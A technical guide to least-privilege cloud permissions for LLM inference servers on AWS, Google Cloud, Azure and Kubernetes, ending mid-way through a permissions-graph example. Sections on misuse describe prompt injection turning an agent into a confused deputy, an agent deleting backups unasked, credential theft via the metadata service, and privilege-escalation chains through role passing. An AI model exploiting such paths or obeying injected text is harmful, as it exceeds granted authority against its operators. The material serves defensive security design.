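# Least privilege for LLM inference services: which cloud permissions a model server needs and which it should never hold

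## What an inference service is and how it holds cloud permissions

A large language model (LLM) is stored as files of numbers called weights. An inference service is the software and machines that load these weights and use them to answer requests by computing a continuation of some text. Engineers also call this work model serving. Many organisations rent the machines from a cloud provider such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud or Microsoft Azure. The service then runs under a workload identity, which is an account with the provider that belongs to a program rather than a person. The account carries permissions, such as to read a certain storage folder, to write logs, and perhaps to start and stop other machines.

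Least privilege is the rule that a program should hold only the permissions its job requires. An inference service has a narrow job, so its list of permissions can be short. To see how short, we can follow one request and note every point where anything calls the cloud provider.

### The path of one request

SageMaker, the AWS product that runs customers' models, is a good example because AWS documents each step. The customer supplies a container image, which is a program packaged with its libraries. SageMaker runs the image as a container, partly isolated from the rest of the machine. The program inside is the serving process, which runs the model and handles untrusted input.

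A client application sends an HTTP request to the model's endpoint, the address at which the service answers. The request first reaches a request router, as AWS's *Internetwork Traffic Privacy* describes, and this router acts as the gateway. According to AWS's *Custom Inference Code with Hosting Services*, SageMaker then strips most of the headers and passes the request to a web server inside the container, which listens on port 8080 and must respond within 60 seconds. The code there runs the model on the input and returns the output in an HTTP response, which SageMaker relays to the client.

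The serving process made no cloud call on that path. The client called AWS, since the gateway belongs to AWS, and needed permission to do so, but the client's identity holds that permission. SageMaker also sends the container a periodic health check, which the container only has to answer.

Most cloud calls happen at start-up, when something must fetch the container image from a registry and the weights from storage. SageMaker copies the weights from S3, the AWS storage service, into a directory that the container can read but should not write to. After start-up, the remaining calls send logs and metrics. But SageMaker launches new containers when a customer updates the endpoint, when it applies security patches and when it replaces an unhealthy machine, so a service that has run untouched for months must still be able to read its weights.

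The serving process doesn't have to make those calls itself. SageMaker's network isolation setting gives the container no AWS credentials and blocks its outbound network calls, according to AWS's *Run Training and Inference Containers in Internet-Free Mode*. SageMaker still does the S3 transfers, outside the container. Its own processes on the machine also deliver the logs and metrics, according to AWS re:Post, the company's question-and-answer site. The model can still answer requests, so answering them does not in itself require cloud credentials.

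Many services cannot run this way without changes. A server that an organisation runs on rented machines often downloads the weights itself at startup and keeps the credentials afterwards. A server that looks up customer records while composing an answer needs access to the database throughout.

### How a cloud permission works

A cloud provider checks each request against written policies. On AWS, a policy attached to an identity lists actions and the resources they apply to, as AWS's *Amazon SageMaker AI API Permissions* sets out, and can add conditions. If the policy's only statement allows `s3:GetObject` on one named file, a program using that identity can read the file but cannot overwrite it, list its folder or read the file next to it, because no statement allows those actions.

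A condition narrows a permission further. The AWS action `iam:PassRole` lets its holder assign an identity to a service. AWS's sample policies for SageMaker include a condition that allows this only when the service is SageMaker, so the holder cannot assign an identity to a virtual machine, for example.

A policy's resource field is easy to overlook. AWS publishes two versions of the policy for a role that hosts a model. Both let the role read stored files, but one applies that permission to `*`, meaning every resource, and the other applies it only to the model's own file. Under the first version, a chatbot's server can also read the payroll exports, unless some other rule stops it.

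The provider denies access by default, refusing any request that no policy allows. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial paper by Saltzer and Schroeder, called this principle "fail-safe defaults" and justified it by what happens when someone makes a mistake. A mistake in a list of what is allowed will probably cause a refusal, which people notice quickly because something stops working, whereas a mistake in a list of what is forbidden leaves access open and ordinary use never reveals it. This also helps explain why cloud identities tend to gather permissions over time, since a missing permission breaks the launch but a surplus one can remain for years without causing an error.

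An identity's effective permissions are everything it can do, directly or by first using one permission to gain another. For example, a server that cannot read a folder but can edit its own policy can grant itself read access. Reading one identity's policy is therefore not enough to determine what that identity can do. Saltzer and Schroeder ask whether there is any way that O'Hara could access file X. Answering this requires checking whether O'Hara has access now, whether he can change the list of people who have access, and whether he can change who may change that list.

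### Where a program gets its credentials

A program has to prove which identity it runs under. On AWS the identity is usually a role, which has no password. A trust policy attached to the role specifies who may assume it, and whoever assumes it receives temporary credentials, which are keys that expire. When a managed service runs a customer's code, it uses a workload identity that AWS calls an execution role. For SageMaker, this role's trust policy lists the SageMaker service.

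On a rented virtual machine, the program fetches the credentials from the metadata service, which is reachable only from inside the machine. According to SANS, a security training organisation, AWS, Azure, Google Cloud and Oracle Cloud all have one, typically at 169.254.169.254. AWS says that in its newer version, the program opens a session with an HTTP PUT request and then uses that session to request the role's credentials. The provider's software libraries do all this automatically, which is better than the older habit of pasting keys into source code.

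However, the metadata service answers any caller on the machine, whether it is the serving process or a newly arrived script. AWS's documentation, quoted in packetmischief.ca's *Amazon EC2 Credential Exfiltration* (2023), warns that "potentially any software running on the instance" can view the metadata. Sessions block certain indirect attacks, but code already running on the machine can also open a session.

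A model server can also get cloud credentials through Kubernetes, a widely used system for running containers across many machines. Each group of containers runs under a service account, and Kubernetes can write a signed token for that account into a file inside the container. A library reads the file and sends the token to the cloud provider, which verifies the signature and returns temporary credentials for the role linked to the account. Any other code that can read the file can use the token to get credentials too.

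Everything in a serving container tends to run as one user, and SageMaker expects containers to run as root, the user with full rights. File permissions could keep some of the code away from the token, but with this setup they usually don't. A tampered library, a plug-in or an intruder's shell therefore has the same access to the credentials as the serving process, and the provider receives correctly signed requests from any of them.

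### Three identities that people confuse

Three identities take part in putting a model online, and a permission that one of them needs is often useless to the others.

| Identity | Who or what uses it | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Deployer | An engineer or an automated release pipeline | Creating the model's entry and its endpoint, and choosing the role under which the server will run |
| Service agent | The provider's own software | Reaching the customer's resources, for instance to fetch an image |
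| Workload identity | The serving process | Whatever the running code requests from the cloud |

AWS's *CreateModel* lists three calls that the deployer makes on SageMaker to create a model, then an endpoint configuration, then an endpoint. SageMaker then starts the containers. The deployer passes the execution role in the first call, according to AWS's *How to use SageMaker AI execution roles* (2026), and so needs `iam:PassRole`. All three calls are control-plane requests, which create, change or delete cloud resources. A running server makes a data-plane request, which uses existing resources, when it reads its weights. A team that copies the deployer's permissions to the server because "deployment needs them" lets the server create infrastructure it will never need to create.

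The other two are harder to tell apart, and providers separate them differently. Google Cloud creates and manages an identity, called a service agent, that its own service uses to reach a customer's resources. According to AWS's *create-model* reference page, SageMaker instead assumes the customer's role to reach the image and the weights, and the same role supplies whatever permissions the inference code needs. Without network isolation, then, the code in the container can also use any permission that the customer added so that SageMaker could fetch something.

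*Identity and access management*, a whitepaper page that AWS now keeps for historical reference, distinguishes roles for people from roles for services and lists a separate role for the inference container. It says a team could run training jobs under the role for its experimental notebooks, but recommends a dedicated training role because reuse would give people more permissions than they need.

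### Least privilege and the confused deputy

Saltzer and Schroeder define least privilege as the principle that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job." Their paper opens with the example of an airline, where a reservation agent can make and cancel bookings, and a boarding agent can also print the passenger list for his own flights. Even with no reason to suspect the reservation agent of anything, the airline may sensibly withhold the list from that agent so that a police request for it reaches the right level of management.

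Saltzer and Schroeder gave two main reasons for the principle. It limits the damage from an accident or error, and it shortens the investigation afterwards. If only one program could have deleted a file, investigators need to audit only that program. For an inference service, the first reason matters more. An intruder in a server that can only read one model and write to one log can copy the model and write junk to the log. That is bad, particularly if the weights are valuable, but the server's permissions allow nothing further. Saltzer and Schroeder did not treat any of their principles as absolute. They saw a violation as a sign of possible trouble and a reason to review the design.

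Least privilege has a limit, because a user can cause a program to misuse a permission it needs for its own work. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler at the timesharing company Tymshare that had permission to write files in its home directory, where it kept usage statistics. The same directory contained the company's billing file. The compiler also let users name a file to receive debugging output, and one user gave the name of the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing information was lost.

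Hardy could find no faulty line of code. The compiler was correct when first written and became wrong when someone added the licence. He concluded that it failed because it ran with authority from two sources, its own licence and the user, and could not specify which to use for a given file. Such a program is a confused deputy, meaning that an outsider can trick it into using its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. Hardy proposed that the user hand the compiler a capability, an unforgeable token that both identifies a file and authorises writing to it. A user without access to the billing file would have had no capability for that file to give the compiler.

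A narrower licence, covering only the statistics file, would have protected the billing file. A user could still have named the statistics file, which Hardy notes also needs protection. Narrow permissions limit what a confused deputy can do for a stranger, but the deputy can still misuse the permissions it has.

The same trick works on a model server. Suppose a server accepts the web address of an image, downloads the image and describes it. A client submits the address of the metadata service, which the server can reach but the client cannot. If the server's answer or error message repeats any of what it fetched, the client may obtain the server's credentials. This technique is called server-side request forgery, and AWS's *Unsecured Credentials*, an entry in a catalogue of attack techniques, lists it as a way to steal credentials from the metadata service.

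### How the server's authority comes to be misused

**An attacker runs code in the server.** A serving process parses untrusted input and depends on third-party libraries, and a flaw in either can let an outsider execute commands. The attacker then obtains the role's credentials from the metadata service, and these can also work outside the machine, as packetmischief.ca describes. With them, the attacker can use every permission the role has, regardless of how the model behaves. Server-side request forgery belongs here as well because it gives the attacker the same credentials.

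**An attacker steers the model through its input.** This attack requires a model that can act. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes agents as AI models that complete a task by calling tools in a loop. A tool binding lets a model call an outside function, such as one that restarts a server. Prompt injection is text placed in the model's input that makes it follow an attacker's instructions. The text can be in a web page or a bug report that the agent reads on behalf of an honest user, who never sees it. The agent is then a confused deputy in Hardy's sense, because it uses the user's authority to carry out the attacker's instructions.

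Filtering out such text is difficult because agents are supposed to pick up new instructions as they work, such as from a tool's documentation. Christodorescu and colleagues distinguish useful adjustment from attack by where the text came from and how far it changes the task, and current agents have trouble assessing where text came from. Training a model to refuse makes attacks less likely to succeed but does not rule them out. If a model guarding access correctly denies unauthorised requests 99% of the time, an attacker can exploit the remaining 1%.

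**The model takes an action nobody asked for.** This can happen without an attacker, because users describe tasks loosely and expect the agent to fill in the rest. Christodorescu and colleagues imagine an agent that is asked to summarise one issue in a bug tracker, finds that it depends on another, and summarises both. Most users would be pleased. But an agent that can delete files and is asked to free disk space may delete the backups. The provider's check would allow this because the identity holds the permission.

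A model without tools cannot use any permission by itself because it only outputs text. In AWS's sample code for SageMaker, that text goes only into the body of the HTTP response. If the model writes a command to delete a storage bucket, the client receives the command as text, and nothing is deleted unless a program executes it. If the client's software executes the command, it does so with the client's permissions. If the serving process executes it, either by design or because a parser mistakenly evaluates the output instead of passing it along, then the model does have a tool, and that tool runs under the server's identity.

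Without tools, a model can't use the server's permissions to follow injected instructions or take actions nobody requested. An attacker who runs code in the server can still use those permissions, and a broad role gives that attacker as much access on a plain chatbot as on an agent. If a tool lets the model execute arbitrary code inside the serving container, that code can request credentials from the metadata service, and the model can then do everything the role allows.

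## Listing the permissions the service needs

A team can work out which permissions an inference service needs by following it from start-up to shutdown and listing every call that any component makes to the cloud provider. For each call, the team records the exact resource involved, down to the folder or repository, so that the permission can be limited to that resource. The team then checks whether the serving process has to make the call itself. If something else can make it, such as the provider's own software, the server doesn't need the permission.

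The list should come from how the service works, with logs of past calls as a check. A month of logs from a healthy server may contain no reads of the model weights, but a replacement server will need to read them. AWS's *Implementing least privilege access for Amazon Bedrock* recommends regular reviews of unused permissions but warns that some are needed only during an incident or a recovery. Lack of use is a reason to check what a permission is for, since the service may need it only twice a year.

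### A 70-billion-parameter model on AWS

Suppose a company serves an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. The model has 70 billion parameters at two bytes each, so its weight files total about 140 GB. The company stores them in the `llm-70b/` folder of an S3 bucket named `example-models`. It keeps the container image in one repository of Amazon ECR, the AWS container image registry, and runs the model on a SageMaker endpoint. The model has no tools, and the server doesn't look anything up while generating an answer.

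The endpoint requires only a few kinds of calls. Start-up involves downloading the image, reading the weights and opening a log. Running the endpoint involves writing log lines and sending metrics, such as the number of requests. At shutdown, the last log lines are sent and SageMaker removes the machine. None of these steps writes to the bucket, and none requires the company's role to start a machine or change anyone's permissions.

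### The CreateModel policy, action by action

AWS publishes a sample policy for the execution role that a deployer passes when calling `CreateModel`. The broad version allows 11 actions on every resource. The scoped version drops `s3:ListBucket` and restricts four of the remaining ten actions to a named file or named repositories. The last column below gives the narrowest resource that should work for the company's model.

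| Action | What it is for | AWS's scoped policy | The 70-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|
| `ecr:GetAuthorizationToken` | Logging in to the image registry | `*` | `*` |
| `ecr:BatchGetImage` | Getting the image's description | Named repositories | One repository |
| `ecr:BatchCheckLayerAvailability` | Checking that the parts of the image exist | Named repositories | One repository |
| `ecr:GetDownloadUrlForLayer` | Getting an address from which to download each part | Named repositories | One repository |
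| `s3:GetObject` | Reading the weights | The model's file | Files in `llm-70b/` |
| `s3:ListBucket` | Listing the files in a bucket | Absent | Absent, or one bucket |
| `logs:CreateLogGroup` | Creating a place for the endpoint's logs | `*` | One log group |
| `logs:CreateLogStream` | Starting a new log there | `*` | Logs in that group |
| `logs:DescribeLogStreams` | Finding the logs that already exist | `*` | One log group |
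| `logs:PutLogEvents` | Writing log lines | `*` | Logs in that group |
| `cloudwatch:PutMetricData` | Sending metrics | `*` | `*` |

Two of the six wildcards in AWS's scoped policy look unavoidable. One is on `ecr:GetAuthorizationToken`. According to AWS's *Actions, resources, and condition keys for Amazon Elastic Container Registry*, this action can't be limited to specific resources, and the token it returns is valid for 12 hours. The wildcard does little harm because AWS checks the other three image actions against individual repositories, so a role allowed to pull from one repository can log in to the registry but can't pull from the others.

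AWS describes `cloudwatch:PutMetricData` as applying to all resources. An intruder with this permission could send false measurements that mislead people or make alarms behave incorrectly. The company has to accept this risk if its role sends metrics.

The four log actions don't need a wildcard. AWS's reference table for log permissions lists a resource type for each, either a log group or a log stream (a single log within a group), so the company can limit them to its endpoint's log group. In the format AWS documents, an address ending in the group's name and `:*` covers every stream in that group. AWS does say that these actions, too, apply to all resources, but its sample policy for tuning jobs, on the same page, limits them to one family of log groups. Naming the log group is worth the few minutes it takes, because a wildcard would let an intruder in the model server add invented lines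 to the logs of unrelated services, and investigators would then have to doubt those logs as well.

The sample policy names a single file for the weights, but a 140 GB model usually comes as many files. AWS's *S3ModelDataSource* explains that SageMaker accepts either one object or a prefix, a shared beginning of file names that works like a folder. The one object can be a compressed archive, which SageMaker unpacks during deployment. In the example in AWS's *Deploying uncompressed models*, the customer gives a prefix and SageMaker downloads the model data without unpacking anything. That suits the company better, so its policy should allow `s3:GetObject` on `example-models/llm-70b/*`. The slash before the asterisk is needed because `example-models/llm-70b*` would also cover a folder called `llm-70b-customer-chats`.

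If the model is stored under a prefix, the service may also need `s3:ListBucket`, since software that copies a whole folder normally has to list its contents. AWS's *How do I resolve Amazon S3 AccessDenied errors* says that `CreateModel` requires only `s3:GetObject`, but that may apply only to a single file. The company can test this by deploying without `s3:ListBucket`. If the launch fails, it can add the permission for this one bucket, as AWS does for tuning jobs. Listing would reveal the names, though not the contents, of any other files in the bucket, which is a reason to keep the model in its own bucket.

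Some configurations need a little more:

- If the company encrypts the bucket with a key held in KMS, the AWS key management service, whoever reads the weights also needs `kms:Decrypt`, and the policy should name that one key.
- SageMaker's deployment guardrails can roll back an update when an alarm goes off. AWS says that the execution role then needs `cloudwatch:DescribeAlarms` on those alarms.
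- A server that looks up customer records needs read access to that database.

A model server should have its own role instead of reusing one from another job. AWS's sample policy for training looks almost the same as the one for hosting, but it also allows `s3:PutObject` because a training job has to save its results. With the training role, a model server could overwrite files, possibly including the weights that the next server will load.

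### Network interfaces on a private network

Many companies run their endpoints inside a virtual private cloud (VPC), a private network within AWS. Connecting a machine to a VPC requires creating a network interface, the virtual equivalent of a network card. For a model in a VPC, AWS tells customers to add nine more actions to the execution role. Four create and delete network interfaces and the permissions to use them, and the other five read the network's configuration.

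These nine actions fail the last test in the procedure because the serving process needs a network interface to exist before it starts but never needs to create one. AWS now has another identity that manages the network interfaces of real-time endpoints. *Using service-linked roles for SageMaker AI Inference* describes this service-linked role, which AWS defines and only SageMaker's inference service can assume. It is roughly what Google Cloud calls a service agent. The role can delete only network interfaces tagged as SageMaker's own, whereas AWS's sample for the execution role contains no such limit.

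The nine actions should be unnecessary for a new real-time endpoint like the company's, even though AWS's page on execution roles still lists them. AWS says customers who use the service-linked role don't have to add the networking permissions. The service-linked role also keeps working if someone changes or deletes the execution role, so SageMaker can keep patching the endpoint's machines.

SageMaker creates the service-linked role when a deployer first creates an endpoint on a private network, but only if the deployer holds `iam:CreateServiceLinkedRole`. Otherwise, it uses the execution role for the network operations. If that role still has the nine actions, SageMaker creates the endpoint successfully, and the team might wrongly conclude that it is using the new role. If the team has removed the actions, the deployment would presumably fail, and the team might restore them, although giving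 the deployer the missing permission is a better fix. AWS's sample for that permission includes a condition that restricts it to SageMaker's inference service.

The company should therefore give its deployer the permission, confirm that the service-linked role exists in the account, remove the nine actions and create a test endpoint. The test matters because the old requirement still applies in some places. On HyperPod, AWS's product for running models on managed clusters, a program called the inference operator deploys the models. If the operator's role cannot create network interfaces, endpoint creation fails, and the fix in AWS's *VPC ENI permission issue* is to add the missing permission to that role.

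The serving process shouldn't share the operator's identity, because it would then hold privileges it doesn't need to answer requests. AWS's *AmazonSageMakerHyperPodInferenceAccess*, a ready-made policy from January 2026, gives the operator administrative privileges over networking, storage, images, certificates and SageMaker itself, all of which it may need to deploy models.

### The same model on other platforms

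If the company moved its model to another platform, it would still have to get the weights onto the server and the logs off it. But platforms differ in which of these calls the serving process makes itself and which the surrounding infrastructure makes.

Azure Machine Learning runs the customer's container under an endpoint identity. If Azure creates this identity, it also assigns the roles. (On Azure a role is a set of permissions, whereas AWS uses the word for an identity.) These roles let the identity pull images from the workspace's registry, read files from the workspace's default datastore and write metrics. They are sensible defaults, since none of them allows the identity to change stored data or create anything. But the reading role covers the whole default datastore, which might hold training data next to the 140 GB of weights. Customers can avoid this by creating the identity themselves,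 but then they also have to choose and assign the roles.

Azure also assigns a role for reading stored secrets, such as passwords, but only if the person creating the endpoint sets a flag requesting it and is already allowed to read those secrets. If the flag isn't set, Azure creates the endpoint without this role. If the flag is set but the person isn't allowed to read the secrets, Azure rejects the endpoint. Without this check, people could get secrets they aren't allowed to read by creating a server that reads and reveals them.

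On Google Cloud, a program's identity is a service account, and a team can create one that only the model server uses. For the 70-billion-parameter model, this account needs to read objects in one bucket. The team should grant that permission on the bucket, because granting it on the project would let the account read every other bucket in the project. Google's managed service pulls the container image through its own service agent, so the model server's account doesn't need access to the registry.

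A company that runs its own servers on Kubernetes can divide permissions further. Poolside, an AI company whose customers can run its models in their own AWS accounts, publishes the nine roles that such a deployment uses. The inference role only allows reading the bucket that holds the model's weights. Separate roles manage network interfaces, load balancers and disks. Another lets the main application access user data and an encryption key, and meter usage for billing. Like the registry login, the metering action can only be granted on all resources (`*`), but that permission belongs to the application's role, not the model server's. Two helper programs that run beside the model server have no role because they make no AWS calls.

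Poolside's design also limits who can use the inference role. The role's trust policy names one Kubernetes service account, so a container running under another account cannot assume the role. The machines also have roles, for joining the cluster and similar work, and Poolside says that containers don't assume them. This is true only if containers cannot fetch the machine's credentials from the metadata service, so the company would have to block that access.

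An application that calls a hosted model needs the fewest permissions. Amazon Bedrock, for example, runs models on AWS's own machines, so the customer has no weights to store and no container image to pull. AWS's sample policy allows three actions on one named model: requesting a complete answer, requesting an answer that arrives in pieces, and starting a batch job. A chat application doesn't need the batch job and probably needs only one of the other two actions.

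If the hosted model is customised and the customer has encrypted it, the caller also needs permission to decrypt it. AWS's sample gives the role that makes requests only `kms:Decrypt`, and only for use through Bedrock. The role that customises the model can also generate data keys and let others use the encryption key. AWS's SageMaker samples similarly separate the permissions for training from those for hosting.

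| Platform | Identity of the running code | What it may do | What others do for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SageMaker | Execution role | Pull one image, read one folder, write to one log group, send metrics | The service-linked role manages network interfaces |
| Azure Machine Learning, automatic roles | Endpoint identity | Pull images from the workspace's registry, read its default datastore, write metrics | The deployer creates the endpoint |
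| Google Cloud, custom account | Service account | Read one bucket | The service agent pulls the image |
| Poolside on Kubernetes | Inference role | Read one bucket | Other roles manage machines, networks and disks |
| Application calling Bedrock | The application's role | Invoke one model | AWS runs the model |

The entries for SageMaker and Azure are longer because, on both platforms, the customer's code runs under the same identity that fetches the container image. The model itself doesn't need more permissions there.

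### Moving the weights to a separate loader

When a company runs the model itself, the running code has permission to read the weights. It reads them once per launch but keeps the permission for as long as it runs. In the strictest design, a separate program called a loader reads the weights, and the serving process has no cloud permissions.

On a Kubernetes cluster, this could work as follows. The loader starts under its own identity, whose only permission is to read `example-models/llm-70b/*`. It copies the 140 GB to a disk and checks the files against known checksums to confirm that they haven't been altered. The serving process then starts under an identity with no permissions, and it can read the disk but not write to it. It writes its logs to standard output, and software on the host collects them and can also collect the metrics. Client requests reach only the serving process, never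 the loader, which holds credentials.

The loader needs its own pod, a group of containers that Kubernetes runs together under one service account. If the loader ran first in the server's pod and then exited, the role would stay attached to the service account, and the server could normally use it.

SageMaker's network isolation is a managed version of the same idea, with SageMaker as the loader. On a private network, according to AWS re:Post, SageMaker normally creates one network interface for the container and another for storage and logging. With isolation on, it creates only the second. The execution role still needs the permissions in the `CreateModel` policy, and they're still worth narrowing, but an intruder in the container can't access them.

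AWS already requires isolation for models that customers get through AWS Marketplace, its shop for third-party software. *Service restrictions and quotas* tells sellers that any call their container makes to the internet or to AWS will fail. Vendors therefore already package models that answer requests without any cloud access.

An intruder in such a server can still read the conversations that pass through it and copy the weights from the disk. Copying the company's open-weight model gains the intruder nothing, since anyone can download the same files. A developer with secret weights would also need to block outbound traffic. SageMaker's isolation blocks it automatically. On Kubernetes, the team has to write separate network rules, because removing a cloud permission doesn't stop a program from sending data to another address.

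AWS gives no load times for isolated containers, so these start-up figures are estimates. Over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection, 140 GB takes about 112 seconds to arrive, whether the server or a loader downloads it. A loader adds time only if the server would otherwise have streamed the weights straight from storage into memory. With a loader, the server has to wait for the whole copy and then read it from disk, which adds 70 seconds at 2 GB per second. The difference should be small on SageMaker, which copies the weights to a local directory before the server starts in either case.

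A team could avoid the loader by putting the weights inside the container image, which the host pulls anyway. That would make the image larger than 140 GB. AWS notes that image size affects how long an endpoint takes to start, and the registry's quotas limit how large an image can be. Changing one line of the server's code would also mean building and storing a new image with all the weights.

When traffic rises, each new server has to wait for its copy of the weights. If the loader runs on every new machine, ten machines download 1.4 TB in total, the same as without a loader. A shared disk avoids the repeated downloads, but ten servers starting at once compete for its bandwidth. The loader can also fail, in which case running servers continue to answer but no new ones can start, and the team may discover this during a traffic surge.

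**Model updates.** The server can no longer fetch a new model by itself. Someone has to run the loader for the new version, start new servers and retire the old ones. The two versions take up 280 GB while they share a disk. This procedure changes little for the company, because SageMaker launches new containers for an endpoint update anyway. The restriction matters more for a server that switches between many models on request, because the loader has to put all of them in place beforehand.

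The design also breaks code that relies on cloud access. *Enabling Network Isolation for SageMaker Model with S3 Access* describes a SageMaker customer who turned on isolation because an AWS tool recommended it, then found that the container could no longer read from or write to S3. Adding a private route to S3 didn't help. The setting is meant to block this access, so the customer had to find another way to move the data. AWS lists two of its ready-made containers, Chainer and SageMaker's reinforcement learning container, as not supporting isolation because they need S3.

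These drawbacks are small for the 70-billion-parameter model. It is a single model that rarely changes, its server needs nothing from the cloud while it runs, and SageMaker provides the loader, so the company should turn isolation on. A server that looks up customer records during a request can't use SageMaker's isolation, because it has to make outbound calls. On Kubernetes, however, a loader can still read the weights for it, so that the server's identity holds only the permission to read those records.

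## Permissions a serving workload should never hold

A cloud provider refuses any request that no policy allows, so a team that grants its model server only the permissions it needs should not have to forbid the rest. Extra permissions often come from ready-made roles. On Google Cloud, a virtual machine can run under a default service account if its creator doesn't choose another identity. Google Cloud warns that this account may hold the Editor role, which allows it to read and modify all resources in the project. With that role, a model server on the machine would hold many of the permissions below without anyone having decided to grant them.

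The table lists nine classes of permission for reviewers to look for, roughly from most to least harmful. The order depends on how much an intruder in the server would gain beyond what the server already has. Each row gives one example per platform. Kubernetes permissions combine a verb with a kind of object, such as `create` on `pods`, while the cloud providers give each action a single name.

| Class | AWS | Google Cloud | Azure | Kubernetes |
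|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Changing permissions or using other identities | `iam:AttachRolePolicy` | `iam.serviceAccounts.setIamPolicy` | `Microsoft.Authorization/roleAssignments/write` | `bind` on `clusterroles` |
| 2. Creating compute or changing code that runs under another identity | `ec2:RunInstances` | `compute.instances.create` | `Microsoft.Compute/virtualMachines/write` | `create` on `deployments` |
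| 3. Writing to the weights, the image registry or the endpoint's configuration | `s3:PutObject` | `storage.objects.create` | `Microsoft.Storage/storageAccounts/blobServices/containers/blobs/write` | `patch` on `deployments` |
| 4. Reading secrets or decrypting with other keys | `secretsmanager:GetSecretValue` | `secretmanager.versions.access` | `Microsoft.KeyVault/vaults/secrets/getSecret/action` | `get` on `secrets` |
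| 5. Changing or deleting logs, alarms and backups | `logs:DeleteLogGroup` | `logging.logs.delete` | `Microsoft.Insights/diagnosticSettings/delete` | `delete` on `volumesnapshots` |
| 6. Listing or reading storage across the account | `s3:ListAllMyBuckets` | `storage.buckets.list` | `Microsoft.Storage/storageAccounts/read` | `list` on `persistentvolumes` |
| 7. Controlling a Kubernetes cluster | `eks:AssociateAccessPolicy` | `container.pods.exec` | `Microsoft.ContainerService/managedClusters/listClusterAdminCredential/action` | `create` on `pods/exec` |
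| 8. Changing firewall and network rules | `ec2:AuthorizeSecurityGroupEgress` | `compute.firewalls.update` | `Microsoft.Network/networkSecurityGroups/securityRules/write` | `delete` on `networkpolicies` |
| 9. Calling other models or agents | `bedrock:InvokeModel` | `aiplatform.endpoints.predict` | `Microsoft.CognitiveServices/accounts/OpenAI/*` | None, since network rules control this |

### Changing permissions and using other identities

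An identity that can change its own permissions can give itself any others, unless a rule above the account blocks it. An identity can also gain permissions indirectly, through another account. On Google Cloud, a program with `iam.serviceAccounts.setIamPolicy` on a second service account can allow itself to impersonate that account, obtain its credentials, and access whatever it can access.

A model server never needs to change permissions to answer a request, so that ability should stay with the people who administer identities. Even whoever deploys the server usually doesn't need it. Microsoft's *Managed identity best practice recommendations* points out that administrators can create an identity and its permissions in advance, so whoever creates the server only needs the right to assign that identity to it.

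The danger of `iam:PassRole` is less obvious, because it lets its holder give a role to an AWS service but not use the role directly. In AWS's example, Alice isn't allowed to perform any S3 actions herself, but if she can pass a service a role that allows them, the service can perform them on her behalf. Google Cloud's equivalent is `iam.serviceAccounts.actAs`, and Azure's is the right to assign a managed identity, which is a workload identity that Azure manages.

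On most AWS services, someone passes the role once, during setup, so a running server doesn't need the `iam:PassRole` permission. Its misuse is also easy to miss, because passing a role is not an API call and CloudTrail, AWS's log of API calls, has no entry for it. Investigators have to find the entry for the action that created or changed the resource and check which role the resource received.

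Google Cloud has not always enforced its check in Cloud Composer, its workflow product. Users could once attach any service account in a project to an environment without permission to impersonate that account. Google Cloud now requires the permission, but the old behaviour persists in organisations where some users deploy environments without it, so anyone there who can create an environment can still attach any of the project's service accounts.

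The best case for an exception is the permission to assume roles. Suppose a service holds documents for 200 customers, and its server assumes a different role for each request, one that can read only that customer's documents. This protects against a bug that looks up the wrong file, but an intruder in the server can assume the 200 roles one after another and get the same access that a single role covering all 200 customers would give.

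For applications whose needs vary over time, Google Cloud recommends putting this power in a separate token broker that issues short-lived credentials to the other components. In the 200-customer service, the broker would also have to check the customer's own login before issuing credentials. Otherwise, an intruder could get credentials for all 200 customers from it.

### Creating machines and changing code that already runs

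Permission to create virtual machines lets an intruder run up a large bill, particularly with the expensive machines that large models need. This permission is much more dangerous if the server can also pass roles, because the intruder can then start a machine under a more powerful role and run their own code with that role's permissions.

According to SRA Labs, which publishes security research, this attack requires an identity with both `iam:PassRole` and the permission for the particular service, and the attacker must be able to influence what the new resource does. A role that virtual machines are allowed to use must also exist, according to Datadog Security Labs' *Introducing Pathfinding.cloud* (2025), which catalogues such combinations on AWS. Neither permission looks remarkable to a reviewer on its own, and deployers have good reasons to hold both.

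An intruder can sometimes avoid passing a role by changing the code of something that already has one. For example, `lambda:UpdateFunctionCode` lets its holder replace the code of an existing function on Lambda, the AWS service that runs short programs on demand. Grzelak explains in *Privilege escalation with SageMaker and there's more hiding in execution roles* that AWS checks `iam:PassRole` only when someone sets the role, so changing the code later doesn't trigger the check. He recommends treating the right to change a resource's start-up code as the right to "run arbitrary code as the execution role."

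Azure's Contributor role carries the same risk. It excludes creating role assignments, as Microsoft's *Azure built-in roles for Privileged* shows, but it allows its holder to manage resources of all types. Microsoft describes a user who has no access to a storage account but can read and write it by running code in an application whose identity does have access. A Contributor that can change such an application's code can do the same.

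`lambda:UpdateFunctionCode` may be harmless in an account where no function has a powerful role. Datadog Security Labs gives several conditions under which it gains an attacker nothing: the account has no functions, the functions have no roles, or nothing ever runs them. But all of these depend on what other teams have created. If one of them added a nightly function with access to the customer database, the model server could gain that access without any change to its own policy.

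A serving process answers requests on the machine it already has, so it shouldn't hold permissions to create machines or change code. The release pipeline should do both, and an autoscaler should add and remove machines as traffic changes. The main exceptions are designs that put the autoscaler inside the server.

### Effective permissions on a small graph

Suppose the company moves its 70-billion-parameter model from SageMaker to virtual machines it manages itself. An engineer wants the server to start copies of itself when traffic rises, so they add `ec2:RunInstances` and `iam:PassRole` on all roles to the server's role. The account also contains a release role and a records role. Virtual machines may use the release role, which publishes new models and can assume the records role to fetch test data.

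We can draw the three roles as a graph in which an arrow means that whoever controls the upper role can also act as the lower one. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, draws AWS accounts the same way.

```
MODEL-SERVER ROLE
read weights, pull image, write logs, send metrics,
pass any role, start machines
        |
        |  iam:PassRole + ec2:RunInstances
        v
RELEASE ROLE
write weights, push images, assume records role
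        |
        |  sts:AssumeRole
        v
RECORDS ROLE
read customer records
```

Let P(x) be the permissions in role x's own policy, and E(x) its effective permissions. To compute E, we start with each role's own permissions and repeatedly add those of every role it has an arrow to:

E₀(x) = P(x)

Eₖ₊₁(x) = Eₖ(x) ∪ the union of Eₖ(y) over all arrows x → y

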